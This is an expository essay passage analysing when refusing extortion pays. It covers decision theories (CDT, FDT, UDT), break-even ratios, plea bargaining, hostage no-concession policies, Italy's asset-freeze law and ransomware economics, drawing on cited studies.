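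Later work looks at other ways to make such improvements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by observing the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments, including to outsiders. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two drivers 6 in total. They agree to write down their moves instead of driving. If both write "dare", they choose an outcome worth 6 in total but pay 24 to an outside investor, which leaves each with −9, as a crash would have. Their incentives are unchanged, but they can sell the right to that payment beforehand. If each dares one time in six, that right is worth 24/36, or two thirds, and selling it at that price raises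 their combined average from 5⅓ to 6.

In tests on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make agreeing on an improvement harder, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

People may also refuse a safe improvement because they fear that the other side will demand more once conflict is less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. As one remedy, it considers requiring each side to make the demands it would have made if the other had rejected the arrangement.

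Extortion shows why such a condition matters. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that if he refuses, she will neither press the button nor lose her $500. If she considers this agreement when deciding whether to threaten him, C and her break-even probability are both zero, so any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile. Bob is safe from the button, but he may receive threats and make payments that the $500 cost would have prevented.

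## The conditions under which refusing pays

Paying occasionally, surrogate goals and safe improvements all limit what a victim loses when an extortioner threatens him despite his policy. The more often this happens, the more he needs them. He can simply refuse if extortioners seldom threaten people who refuse, but he loses less by paying if they threaten refusers nearly as often as anyone else.

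### The victim's break-even

Let a be the chance that Alice threatens Bob if his policy is to pay, and b the chance if his policy is to refuse. Suppose that she carries out every threat he refuses. Paying then costs him aD on average and refusing costs him bH, so refusing is cheaper when bH < aD, or

b / a < D / H.

The left-hand side is the relative risk of a threat, and the right-hand side is the victim's break-even. Bob's break-even is one tenth, so refusing has to cut his risk by more than 90 percent. How common threats are doesn't matter. For example, if Alice threatens one payer in five, Bob should refuse when she threatens fewer than one refuser in fifty.

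The ratio D / H has already appeared as Ellsberg's critical risk, the chance of punishment above which a causal victim pays. Both rules follow from a more general one. If the extortioner punishes a refusal with probability r, refusing costs brH on average and is cheaper when

(b / a) × r < D / H.

A victim who follows causal decision theory treats a threat as fixed once it has arrived. This amounts to setting b / a to 1, which gives Ellsberg's rule. A victim who follows functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless decision theory (UDT) does the same arithmetic but uses the value b / a had before the threat arrived.

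| Case | Demand | Harm | Victim's break-even | Threats per 1,000 refusers at break-even, if every payer gets one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 2/3 | 667 |
| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | 1/10 | 100 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 |

Soares and Fallenstein say the virus would cost the agent at least $150 million, so the first break-even is at most two thirds. If the crash cost the agent $300 million, that break-even would be one third.

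### Small demands and great harms

The smaller the demand relative to the harm, the more accurately the extortioner has to recognize refusers before refusing makes sense. In Counterfactual Blackmail, an agent should refuse even if the researcher mistakes 60 percent of refusers for payers. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing doesn't make sense if the blackmailer mistakes even one refuser in 500 for a payer, because each mistake costs the victim a thousand times what she would have paid.

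In Schwarz's objection to FDT, a fallible blackmailer demands $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, FDT recommends paying, as Schwarz does, unless the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser for every million payers. The example therefore counts against FDT only if the blackmailer predicts people far more accurately than anyone could.

Extortioners usually choose the demand. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann remarks that Bob might pay $10 because it is negligible beside the loss of $10,000. The break-even point explains why even a victim with a policy of refusing should consider paying such a small demand. At $10, refusing is the better policy only if Alice threatens refusers less than a thousandth as often as payers, while at $9,000 Bob could refuse if she threatened refusers up to nine tenths as often.

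If Alice lowers her demand, however, she needs a higher chance of payment to profit. A $10 demand requires a 98 percent chance, compared with about 5 percent for a $9,000 demand. Baumann notes that a larger threat has a similar drawback, since it usually costs more to carry out. He leaves open how an extortioner would balance the two, but expects she would not always choose the largest threat available.

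### The error rate in Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the extortioner in Mechanical Blackmail always threatens a victim who would pay, and threatens a refuser with probability 0.0009 because he wrongly expects her to pay. Paying then costs the victim $1,000, and refusing costs her an average of $900 (0.0009 × $1,000,000). FDT therefore recommends refusing, even if she is holding the letter and knows that he has misjudged her.

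They then say that FDT would pay if the chance of error were 0.011 percent. This must be a slip, because that rate is about an eighth of the one at which they have just recommended refusing, and refusing would cost only $110 on average. A more accurate extortioner can't make refusing a worse policy. The break-even rate is 0.1 percent, and they almost certainly meant 0.11 percent, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average and paying is cheaper.

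The slip doesn't affect the argument, but the corrected figures leave a narrow margin. Under FDT, the victim should accept the loss of $1,000,000 if the extortioner's error rate is nine in 10,000, but pay $1,000 if it is eleven. In a one-shot case she has no record of his past mistakes, and nobody could estimate his error rate that precisely from a letter.

A victim can infer something about an extortioner's accuracy from what he stands to lose. Suppose that half of all victims would pay. For every pair of one payer and one refuser he considers, an extortioner with an error rate of 0.09 percent gains $1,000 from the payer and expects to lose $900 on the refuser. At 0.11 percent he expects to lose $1,100, so he should give up. Publication costs him exactly as much as it costs the victim, so he stops making money at the same error rate at which she should start paying. An extortioner who profits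 from such a population is therefore accurate enough that she should refuse. If more than half of victims pay, he can profit with a higher error rate, so she can't be as confident that he is accurate enough.

Alice's decision to threaten Bob is no evidence that she can predict whether he will pay. She loses far less than he does when she presses the button, and if half of all victims paid, she would profit even if she chose her victims at random.

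### Victims who can bluff

Extortioners also make the opposite mistake and overlook people who would have paid. The better a payer can bluff, the less he would gain by actually refusing. Suppose Bob's policy is to pay, but he bluffs well enough that Alice takes him for a refuser half the time. Then a is one half, and a policy of paying costs him only $500 on average. Refusing would be better only if b were below 5 percent, instead of 10.

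Other people's bluffs can also hurt Bob. Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that victims want to appear unwilling to pay whatever their real policy is, so an extortioner should believe them only as far as the evidence supports them. If Alice has heard of many people who swore never to pay and then paid, she will discount Bob's oath as well, and b will rise.

A victim who really would refuse therefore wants the extortioner to predict her well. Baumann mentions an argument that the side that is worse at predicting has the advantage, because the other side can verify its commitments. That fits a refuser whose policy Alice can read. But he also thinks it is unclear whether better prediction on both sides would favour the victim, since an extortioner can make visible commitments too.

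### An extortioner who sees only the crowd

Many extortioners know little about the people they threaten. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) considers it unlikely that an attacker in a standard ransomware attack can accurately predict what a victim is willing to pay. At best, he may know how victims behave on average.

For such an extortioner, a equals b, so the relative risk is 1. The break-even is below 1 because D is smaller than H, so a single victim facing a credible threat does better to pay. FDT and UDT agree with causal decision theory here unless the victim's choice is linked to other people's.

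Holding out for a lower price may not help a victim. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) explains that criminals with many victims can't easily offer one of them a discount, because the others would want it too. They do better to set the ransom that earns the most across the whole group and commit not to negotiate.

Suppose Alice has 100 potential victims who each face the same stakes as Bob. She can't tell which of them would pay, and she must threaten all of them or none. If 40 would pay, she gains $40,000 from them and spends $30,000 punishing the other 60.

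| Victims who would pay | Alice's average result per threat | Does she threaten? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +$100 | Yes |
| 39 | +$85 | Yes |
| 34 | +$10 | Yes |
| 33 | −$5 | No |
| 30 | −$50 | No |

If one of the 40 payers switches to refusing, he reduces Alice's average profit by $15 and increases his own loss by $9,000, but she still threatens everyone. If seven switch, she stops, and all 100 victims benefit. The 40 who would have paid save $1,000 each, and the 60 who were already refusing save $10,000 each, so the 60 receive $600,000 of the $640,000 total benefit.

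A victim who cares only about his own money should switch to refusing if he is more than 90 percent sure that his refusal will be the one that stops the threats. This is the same break-even as Bob's, because the relative risk is now the chance that Alice goes ahead despite his refusal. If he valued the other victims' money as much as his own, a chance of about 1.3 percent would be enough. With 34 payers, a refusal that stopped the threats would save the group $694,000, while one that failed would cost it an extra $9,000.

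Baumann calls measures against extortion a public good, meaning they benefit people whether or not they contribute. He compares this to a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would rather let others do the work, though the people most vulnerable to extortion have the most reason to contribute. Refusal in Alice's crowd is easier to maintain than this comparison suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, people gain by defecting even if everybody else cooperates. But once 67 of Alice's victims refuse, she leaves them alone, and nobody loses anything by refusing. The hard part is getting from 60 refusers to 67. After that, the danger is that some of them become willing to pay again and nobody notices, because there are no threats to test them.

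Free-riding can also hurt the extortioner. Baumann imagines that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If she threatens all ten together, each may refuse, hoping the others will pay enough to satisfy her. Anyone who does pay may still lose the rest of his money because somebody else refused. Baumann thinks this might make extortion less feasible, but he isn't confident. Here one threat covers the whole group, whereas in the crowd of 100 Alice can punish each refuser separately.

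### Communal blackmail

Alice gains nothing by punishing any of those 100 victims. In *Blackmail, continued*, a LessWrong post about blackmail directed at a whole group, Stuart Armstrong considers an extortioner who does gain by punishing a victim. His example is a common view of plea bargaining in the United States, in which prosecutors threaten defendants with a huge number of charges so that they will plead guilty to a lesser one and spare the state the expense of a trial. To keep the threat credible, the prosecutors occasionally have to try someone who rejected the offer and get him an extreme sentence.

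A defendant who announces that he will never accept such an offer invites prosecutors to make an example of him. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in to blackmail. If all defendants followed UDT, they would all refuse, and nobody would threaten them. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read each other's minds, prosecutors would see that punishing UDT agents didn't frighten other defendants, and would leave the UDT agents alone. He thinks neither condition holds in the real world.

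One reader doubted that plea bargaining should count as blackmail, since the prosecutor is using valid laws. Under Elhauge's baseline, this depends on what the prosecutor would have done if he couldn't bargain. He is giving a warning if he would have brought the charges anyway, but making a contrived threat if he adds them only to obtain a plea.

An extortioner may even profit from punishing a refuser. If frightened onlookers pay Alice an extra $600 each time she punishes one, she makes $100 each time. She then profits from refusers as well as payers, and she may seek out a conspicuous refuser because punishing him will frighten more people. In that case b is greater than a, so refusing makes a threat more likely.

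Refusers might escape if they could prove to the extortioner that they will never pay. Another reader suggested that this would work however few refusers there were. The reply was that the extortioner must also convince everyone else that he can tell refusers from payers. If people who would otherwise pay see him let a refuser go, they may think they can refuse too. So his decision to spare a refuser depends partly on what the payers believe, which the refuser can't control.

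The discussion also covered whether prosecutors respond to such signals at all. One reader compared the standard prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens everyone with many charges, accepts a guilty plea, and otherwise seeks the maximum. A prosecutor following this script would ignore any signal from a defendant. The counterargument was that prosecutors follow the script because it works, or because their superiors reward them for it, so they would change it if it stopped working. But a few refusals wouldn't be enough to cause that. Either most defendants would have to refuse, or seeking the maximum would have to be much worse for prosecutors than it is now.

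### When one victim's choice can count as many

In the same discussion, a reader said that ten refusers among 1,000 payers would be too few to protect themselves. Alice's payoffs support this, since she would collect $1,000,000 from the payers and spend $5,000 punishing the refusers. Her threats would be unprofitable only if there were more than 2,000 refusers alongside the 1,000 payers.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), victims who use the same decision procedure can each treat their own decision as settling what all of them do. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example with ten voters. Voting costs each of them $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they know that they all follow causal decision theory and have no prior reason to expect the others to vote, nobody votes. If they all follow FDT, each sees that the others will reason the same way, so they all vote.

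Among Alice's 100 victims, the same reasoning would work if at least seven of the 40 payers were linked in this way. With only six, it would fail completely because 34 people would still pay. A victim also needs to be much surer of the link than a voter does. A voter risks $1,000 to gain $1,000,000, so voting is worthwhile if there is more than one chance in a thousand that the other nine will vote too. Bob risks an extra $9,000 to save $1,000, so he needs to be more than 90 percent sure that enough others will refuse along with him. At the stakes of Mechanical Blackmail, he would need to be more than 99.9 percent sure. The voting example therefore makes acting on a shared procedure look much safer than it is for victims of extortion.

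Victims can replace this link with an ordinary agreement. Readers of Armstrong's post proposed a mutual fund against blackmail, whose members clearly signal their membership, and payments to whoever can refuse at the lowest cost. Suppose the 100 victims promise to reimburse seven payers for all their losses from refusing. Those seven then have no reason to pay, even if they follow causal decision theory. If Alice knows about the promise, she expects only 33 payments and makes no threats, so the fund never spends the $70,000 it set aside. Someone still has to organise the fund, and each victim would prefer that the others provide the money.

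If the extortioner can punish only a few people, each refusal can also protect the other victims by lowering r for them. A reader cited estimates that plea bargains settle more than 90 percent of American criminal cases, and argued that the courts could not handle the trials if plea bargaining stopped. Suppose that Alice can press her button only five times. If 60 victims refuse and she picks five of them at random, each has a one in twelve chance of losing $10,000. The expected loss is about $833, less than the $1,000 demand, so even a causal victim should refuse. With 40 refusers, the expected loss would be $1,250, so he should pay.

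The same reader recalled an attempt to organise the defendants in one court district to overload the court by rejecting all plea bargains, but he couldn't remember how the attempt ended. He guessed that it failed because each defendant would be tempted to take a deal while the others held out.

### What refusal depends on

Economists who study terrorism have set out similar conditions for governments that pledge never to negotiate over hostages. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) summarises a model that Harvey Lapan and Sandler published in 1988. In the model, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects whether an attempt to take hostages succeeds. The terrorists then decide whether to attack, and if they capture somebody, the government gives in or refuses.

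In this model, the pledge works only if four conditions hold. The terrorists must believe it, both sides must have all the relevant information, the terrorists must gain only when the government concedes, and protection must be good enough to stop them from taking hostages. Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice. The last has little to do with refusal, because a government never has to decide whether to pay if terrorists can't take hostages.

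The condition about information matters because the break-even treats H, the loss from refusing, as known. Bob knows what he would lose, but a government doesn't know H until it learns who the hostage is. It may sincerely intend to refuse and then regret its pledge when terrorists capture somebody important enough. If it makes an exception for such people, its real policy is to refuse when H is low and pay when H is high. Kidnappers who understand this will look for important hostages.

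The requirement that terrorists gain only from concessions fails if they want publicity or martyrdom. Sandler and Arce note that a fanatical group may attack even if it believes the pledge, because it benefits from a refusal or a failed mission. This benefit has the same effect as a prosecutor's gain from making an example of someone, but it doesn't depend on other victims watching.

The table lists the conditions for refusal when the extortioner can carry out his threat. The last condition matters only if he judges his victims as a group or punishes one to frighten the others.

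| Condition | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|
| The extortioner can read the victim's policy | He threatens refusers as often as payers, so b / a is 1. A victim acting alone does better to pay. |
| The extortioner responds to the policy | An unconditional extortioner also makes b / a equal to 1, however clearly he can see that the victim will refuse. Refusing helps only if it discourages people from becoming unconditional extortioners. |
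| Threats cost the extortioner something | If C and K are both zero, he loses nothing by threatening a refuser, and the slightest chance of payment is enough reason to try. |
| The extortioner gains nothing from punishing | He may threaten people because he expects them to refuse. If he prefers them to payers, b is greater than a. |
| Enough other victims refuse | Threats remain profitable, and the lone refuser loses H without protecting himself or anyone else. |

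## What kidnapping and ransomware show about refusal

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs make real demands of people who sometimes refuse, so their behavior can help test the factual premise of the case for refusing, that extortioners have less reason to threaten people they expect to refuse. These are not one-shot cases, because the governments and companies involved usually expect more threats. The evidence can't settle what a victim who will never face another threat should do once one has arrived.

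Kidnapping also divides the victim's role. The hostage suffers the harm, while a family, an employer or a government decides whether to pay.

### The American pledge

The U.S. no-concessions policy, the best-known policy of refusal, began without much planning. In a RAND Corporation review, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) traces it to a series of kidnappings of diplomats. When Brazilian guerrillas seized the American ambassador in 1969, Brazil freed 15 prisoners to get him back. The United States held that the host country had to protect diplomats, and it tacitly approved several similar exchanges. The main U.S. aim was to keep other governments from leaving the problem to Washington.

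In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's killer. Answering a question at a press conference, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. Within hours, the group murdered both Americans and a Belgian official. Nixon's refusal became general policy, which officials now defend mainly as a deterrent.

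Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, built the model behind the four conditions for such a pledge that Sandler and Arce list. In a simplified version of it, let f be the probability that the attack fails and q the probability that a government whose citizens are captive concedes. The terrorists gain M from a concession and N from holding hostages without one, and they lose F if the attack fails. They attack when

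(1 − f)[qM + (1 − q)N] > fF.

If the government never concedes, q is zero, but terrorists who value publicity have a positive N and still attack as long as

f < N / (N + F).

If the publicity is worth as much to kidnappers as they would lose in a failed attack, the government can deter them only by both refusing their demands and foiling more than half of their attacks.

The pledge also has to keep q at zero, which is difficult when the hostages are important enough. Sandler and Arce point out that the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and that Israel, another country with a policy of never negotiating, was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. They think a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a costly penalty to keep it from giving in, as Bob's contract never to pay did for him.

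### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

In 2012, David Cohen, a senior US Treasury official, said that kidnappers looking for ransom seemed to avoid Americans and Britons because they knew they wouldn't be paid. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this idea by comparing the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland. They used a statistical model to estimate how often kidnappings happen and to look for dates when the rate changed.

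Researchers found that when kidnappers won concessions, more kidnappings followed. Depending on the group of countries, the increase was between 64 and 87 percent for 2001 to 2013, and between 26 and 57 percent for 1978 to 2013.

Jenkins reports how often the kidnappers in their data won a concession:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
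| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers did slightly better with American hostages than with those from countries known for paying. Jenkins suggests that other governments' concessions and secret American deals over hostages in Lebanon may explain this. After 2001 they did worse with Americans, as expected, but only by about 13 percentage points. If a kidnapper cares only about concessions, this gap changes his decision only when the chance of success he needs to break even is between about 11 and 24 percent. Below that range he profits from taking either nationality, and above it he profits from neither.

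Refusal may therefore have prevented kidnappings without visibly reducing their number. According to Brandt and colleagues, the United States and Britain would have seen an increase if they had conceded more often. The researchers expect terrorists to keep seizing Americans and Britons for publicity and out of grievance.

### Hostages by country

However, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the Washington think tank New America, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage abroad from 2001 to 2016. The United States, which refuses to make concessions, had the most hostages, with 225. Italy had 148, France had 143, and Britain, which also refuses, was fourth with 137.

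These totals don't measure risk, because they leave out how many people from each country kidnappers could have reached. If three times as many Americans as French people were working or travelling in dangerous places, each American faced about half the risk that each French person did, even though more Americans were taken. We therefore can't tell from the totals whether refusal protects people, only that it hasn't made Americans rare among hostages.

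The study has clearer results on what happens after capture. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from the European Union, excluding Britain, but only 33 percent of the British and 25 percent of the Americans. The Islamic State (ISIS) held 16 continental Europeans and four Americans in Syria. Fourteen of the Europeans came home, but none of the Americans did.

Another possible reason is that jihadists are especially hostile to the United States, which Jenkins thinks may be a major factor. But he also cites a 2015 study from West Point, the US military academy, which points out that jihadists see France in a similar way and still release French hostages much more often.

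France provides a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2010, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths that New America recorded came after the failed raid that marked this change. The comparison is hard to interpret because France changed two things at once. At least five of the hostages died in rescue attempts or were killed by captors in retaliation for real or threatened raids. France also did not stop paying altogether, and it paid ISIS in 2014.

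### Does refusal save hostages' lives?

Refusal appears to reduce the number of hostages and raise the danger to each one. The two effects can be combined only roughly, because the estimates come from different sets of kidnappings.

The West Point study found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages. Suppose that under a policy of refusal the groups take 100 Americans and kill 47. If concessions led to 87 percent more kidnappings, the upper estimate from Brandt and colleagues, the groups would take 187 Americans and, at the death rate for other Westerners, kill about 22. On these figures, more than twice as many hostages die under refusal as under concessions.

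But that assumes concessions would have lowered the American death rate to 12 percent. If jihadists kill Americans partly out of hatred, the rate would have stayed higher. If conceding leads to 87 percent more kidnappings, it saves lives only if it brings the rate below 25 percent. With 64 percent more, the rate has to fall below 29 percent, and nobody knows whether concessions would lower it that far.

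If conceding increases kidnappings by 64 to 87 percent, as estimated above, refusing reduces them to between 53 and 61 percent of the number under concession. Refusing is then better for the victim only if meeting a demand is more than about half as bad as what follows from refusing it. For Bob, paying is only a tenth as bad, so he should pay an extortioner who responds this weakly to refusal.

A government could reasonably refuse for other reasons, even if refusal deterred nobody. Ransoms buy weapons, and Jenkins suggests thinking of each payment as the number of AK-47s it would buy. Freeing prisoners undermines the courts and may put dangerous people back on the streets. These reasons don't apply to a single victim who cares only about his own losses.

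### Why the findings conflict

Brandt and colleagues conclude that concessions encourage kidnapping, while New America and the West Point study find little sign that kidnappers choose victims by their governments' policies. But Brandt and colleagues examine how the rate of kidnapping changes after kidnappers succeed, and the other studies mostly compare nationalities. If a ransom for a Spaniard encourages a gang to seize more foreigners of all nationalities, kidnappings will rise without the gang targeting Spaniards in particular.

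Many kidnappers also have little choice of victim. Jenkins describes criminal gangs that seize whomever they can and sell the hostages to terrorists, who learn only later what each is worth. More French people may be taken in North Africa simply because more of them are there. In that case, the kidnappers didn't choose their victims by nationality, even though nationality determines how the kidnapping ends.

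Governments and families also hide what they pay, so researchers may record a paid release as one without concessions. New America's study used data from the nonprofit Hostage US, press reports, government documents and academic studies, according to its press release, *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*. Jenkins notes that much of the best information on ransoms belongs to private consultants and insurers.

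Secrecy also affects kidnappers, who may not believe a government that says it never pays. In 2014, an al-Qaeda affiliate in Syria released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after Qatar negotiated with it. Everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but Qatar had reportedly helped arrange ransoms for Europeans, and many people suspected a deal. The United States also lets families and companies pay. A kidnapper who wants money doesn't care whether it comes from the Treasury or an employer, so the official policy may give him no reason to stop.

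There are also few cases to study. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 Americans kidnapped from 1970 to 2016, or about eight a year. They include 118 taken by unknown perpetrators, who Jenkins thinks were mostly criminals after cash. Another 18 were taken by remote tribal groups or by individuals, some of them mentally ill, who had probably never heard of the policy. The total was 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with the figures for 1993 missing) and 48 in the 2000s. A policy that officially dates from 1973 doesn't explain this pattern, but with so few cases a real effect would be easy to miss.

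RAND's early research compared three South American countries with different policies. Brazil conceded, and the number of prisoners it released rose from 15 for the American ambassador to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused, but its guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often for publicity. In Argentina the government refused while companies paid, so the guerrillas turned from officials to executives. Their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

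By the mid-1970s, kidnapping had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means, and he considers the capture of kidnappers the strongest influence on how common the crime is. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. In the extortion game, the risk of arrest raises K, and a high enough K deters threats even against targets who are certain to pay.

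### Italy freezes families' assets

A government that wants private victims to refuse can try to make payment impossible. In March 1991, an Italian law made it compulsory to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and his close family, which magistrates had previously done at their discretion. It also restricted insurance against kidnapping. If the law had worked perfectly, it would have reduced D, the kidnapper's gain from a successful demand, to almost nothing.

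Kidnapping almost disappeared from Italy, but most of the decline came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study centred on the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) count 688 kidnappings for ransom from 1968 to 2012. The average fell from 46 a year between 1974 and 1984, when there were 511 in total, to about ten a year between 1985 and 1994. They regard the law as a weak explanation and give more weight to the police, harsher prison terms and the government's fear of losing votes. The drug trade also offered kidnappers a safer income, but Barbieri and Mete think this explains only part of the decline.

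They also think ransom payments very likely continued after 1991. Families looked for other ways to pay, and agents of the state had long used intermediaries and secret funds to get hostages released. A government that forbids families to pay but quietly pays on their behalf still rewards kidnappers, so it does not have a policy of refusal that would deter them.

One of the last cases shows that paying D may not remove the threat. The 'Ndrangheta kidnapped Cesare Casella in January 1988 and at first demanded eight billion lire. That August his family paid one billion, which the kidnappers called a first instalment before demanding two billion more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, and on Christmas Eve 1989 armed police ambushed the men who came to collect the second payment. Casella freed himself the following month, after 743 days.

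The freeze may have changed how kidnappers operated. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) analysed 134 victims who survived kidnapping in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. In the first model, the law had no significant effect on how long captivity lasted. After accounting for a trend towards longer kidnappings, the researchers estimated that captivity was about three times as likely to end on any given day under the law as before it.

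That average combines two kinds of case. After 1991, some kidnappings ended within days, while others lasted about 200 days on average. In the short ones, the kidnapper may take his victim to a cash machine and collect what he can before the authorities know about the kidnapping. In the long ones, relatives may need months to raise money secretly through friends. The freeze makes a large ransom harder to collect, but a kidnapper can instead take a smaller one quickly, which also lowers his own costs.

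Detotto and colleagues say that their data can't show how the law affected the decision to kidnap. Only 14 percent of their cases date from 1990 or later, and they exclude the 28 victims who died. Their data also include only reported kidnappings, and a freeze gives families a reason not to report them. Part of any fall in the official figures could therefore be a fall in reporting.

A later research summary, the book chapter *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019), is more favourable to such laws. It states that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but warns of unintended effects on deaths and the length of captivity. The Italian figures are compatible with a modest reduction but can't support a large one, because kidnapping had already fallen so far by 1991.

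### Why ransomware is harder to deter

A kidnapper has to guard and feed his hostage, and each day brings another chance of arrest. A ransomware gang, by contrast, breaks into a poorly protected network, encrypts the files and then demands money for the key. By the time it learns whether the victim will pay, it has already done the damage, so it can punish a refusal just by keeping the key. C is therefore close to zero, and the gang's break-even probability is roughly K / D.

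Suppose a gang spends $2,000 on each additional attack and demands $100,000. It breaks even if one victim in 50 pays. If half of them pay, it makes an average of $48,000 per attack, and if a quarter pay, it still makes $23,000. Halving the share of victims who pay would therefore cut the gang's profit by more than half, but each attack would still be worth making. The gang might stop if the smaller profit no longer covered large fixed costs, such as writing the software.

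If payment became less common while attacks continued, that wouldn't show that gangs ignore their victims' behavior, because the share of victims who pay might still be far above break-even. A fall in attacks wouldn't prove that refusal works, since arrests or better security could have caused it. Better security raises K, and good backups lower H by letting a victim restore his files, which gives him less reason to pay under any decision theory.

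Refusing to pay a gang that picks targets for their weak defences mainly protects potential victims as a group, so some governments have tried to require it by law. North Carolina and Florida forbid state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware gangs, and in 2025 the British government proposed banning payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure.

A ban on ransom payments is public, which gives it an advantage over a company's private resolution to refuse. It deters attacks on public bodies only if the gang knows whose network it has entered and believes the government will keep to the ban when a hospital or water company stops working. Lapan and Sandler's problem of the important hostage arises here too, because a government may regret the ban most when H is highest.

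Past kidnappings suggest two ways a ban could appear to work better than it does. Gangs may turn to private companies, as Argentina's guerrillas did, so attacks on public bodies would fall while the total stayed the same. Or some victims may pay through intermediaries and not report the attack, as some Italian families apparently did. To evaluate a ban, researchers would have to compare attacks on covered organisations with attacks on similar uncovered ones, before and after it took effect, and count them without relying on victims' reports. Even this comparison could miss a real benefit if gangs can't tell the two groups apart before they strike, because attacks on both would fall together.

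## Whether refusing is rational once the threat is real

Suppose Bob has chosen to refuse because extortioners rarely threaten refusers, but Alice misjudges him and sets the timer. Nobody is watching, and he will never meet another extortioner. He can pay $1,000 or lose $10,000.

Suppose there are 100 victims like Bob, and extortioners threaten every payer but only one refuser in twenty. If all 100 would pay, they lose $100,000 in total. If all 100 would refuse, five are threatened and lose $50,000 in total. Refusing is the cheaper policy, yet each of the five could still save $9,000 by paying. Their paying would cost the other 95 nothing, because the extortioners have already left them alone. The dispute is whether to judge the five's choice by its results for them now, or by the results of being disposed to make it.

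### Two ways of comparing payers and refusers

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) say that its followers end up with more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom one compares. Among people facing a threat, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $10,000. Over whole lives, counting the occasions when extortioners chose not to threaten, refusers lose $500 on average and payers $1,000. Schwarz thinks the lifetime comparison is the right one for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. He concedes that FDT could, in the real world, leave people who care only about themselves better off, but he denies that this makes it rational to refuse a threat that has already been made.

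A reader replied under Schwarz's post that the cases in which refusers do worse are either impossible or rare. A perfect predictor never threatens a refuser, and a fallible one threatens refusers less often than payers, so refusers still do better on average. Schwarz said he had fallible predictors in mind and agreed about the average. But he preferred to judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish causal agents generally do better by that measure, though he concedes he can't prove it is the better measure.

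Neither test is neutral between causal decision theory (CDT) and FDT. Schwarz's test gives full weight to the misjudged refuser's situation, however rarely refusers end up in it, and so holds the problem fixed, as CDT does. The reader's test weights each situation by how often a follower of the theory being tested would face it, as FDT does.

Schwarz also argues that FDT can lose the lifetime comparison, because it considers more than the agent's own disposition. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. An agent who follows causal decision theory reasons that he already exists and stays childless.

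Like Bob, the son accepts a loss for the sake of something already settled. But Alice examined Bob's disposition before she acted, whereas the son's disposition had no effect on his father. An engineer who considered only the effects of an agent's own disposition would build an agent that refuses extortion and stays childless. The Procreation case is therefore a problem for FDT, but not for every argument for refusing extortion.

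### Fair problems

Any decision theory does badly if somebody sets out to punish its followers. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) says he would hope his child adopted any other theory in a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. They claim that FDT appears to do best whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand.

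Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The punishment depends only on what people do, but that agent is always punished, while followers of other theories may escape it. It seems fairer to compare her result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting like a copy of himself, but they have no general method for finding such counterparts.

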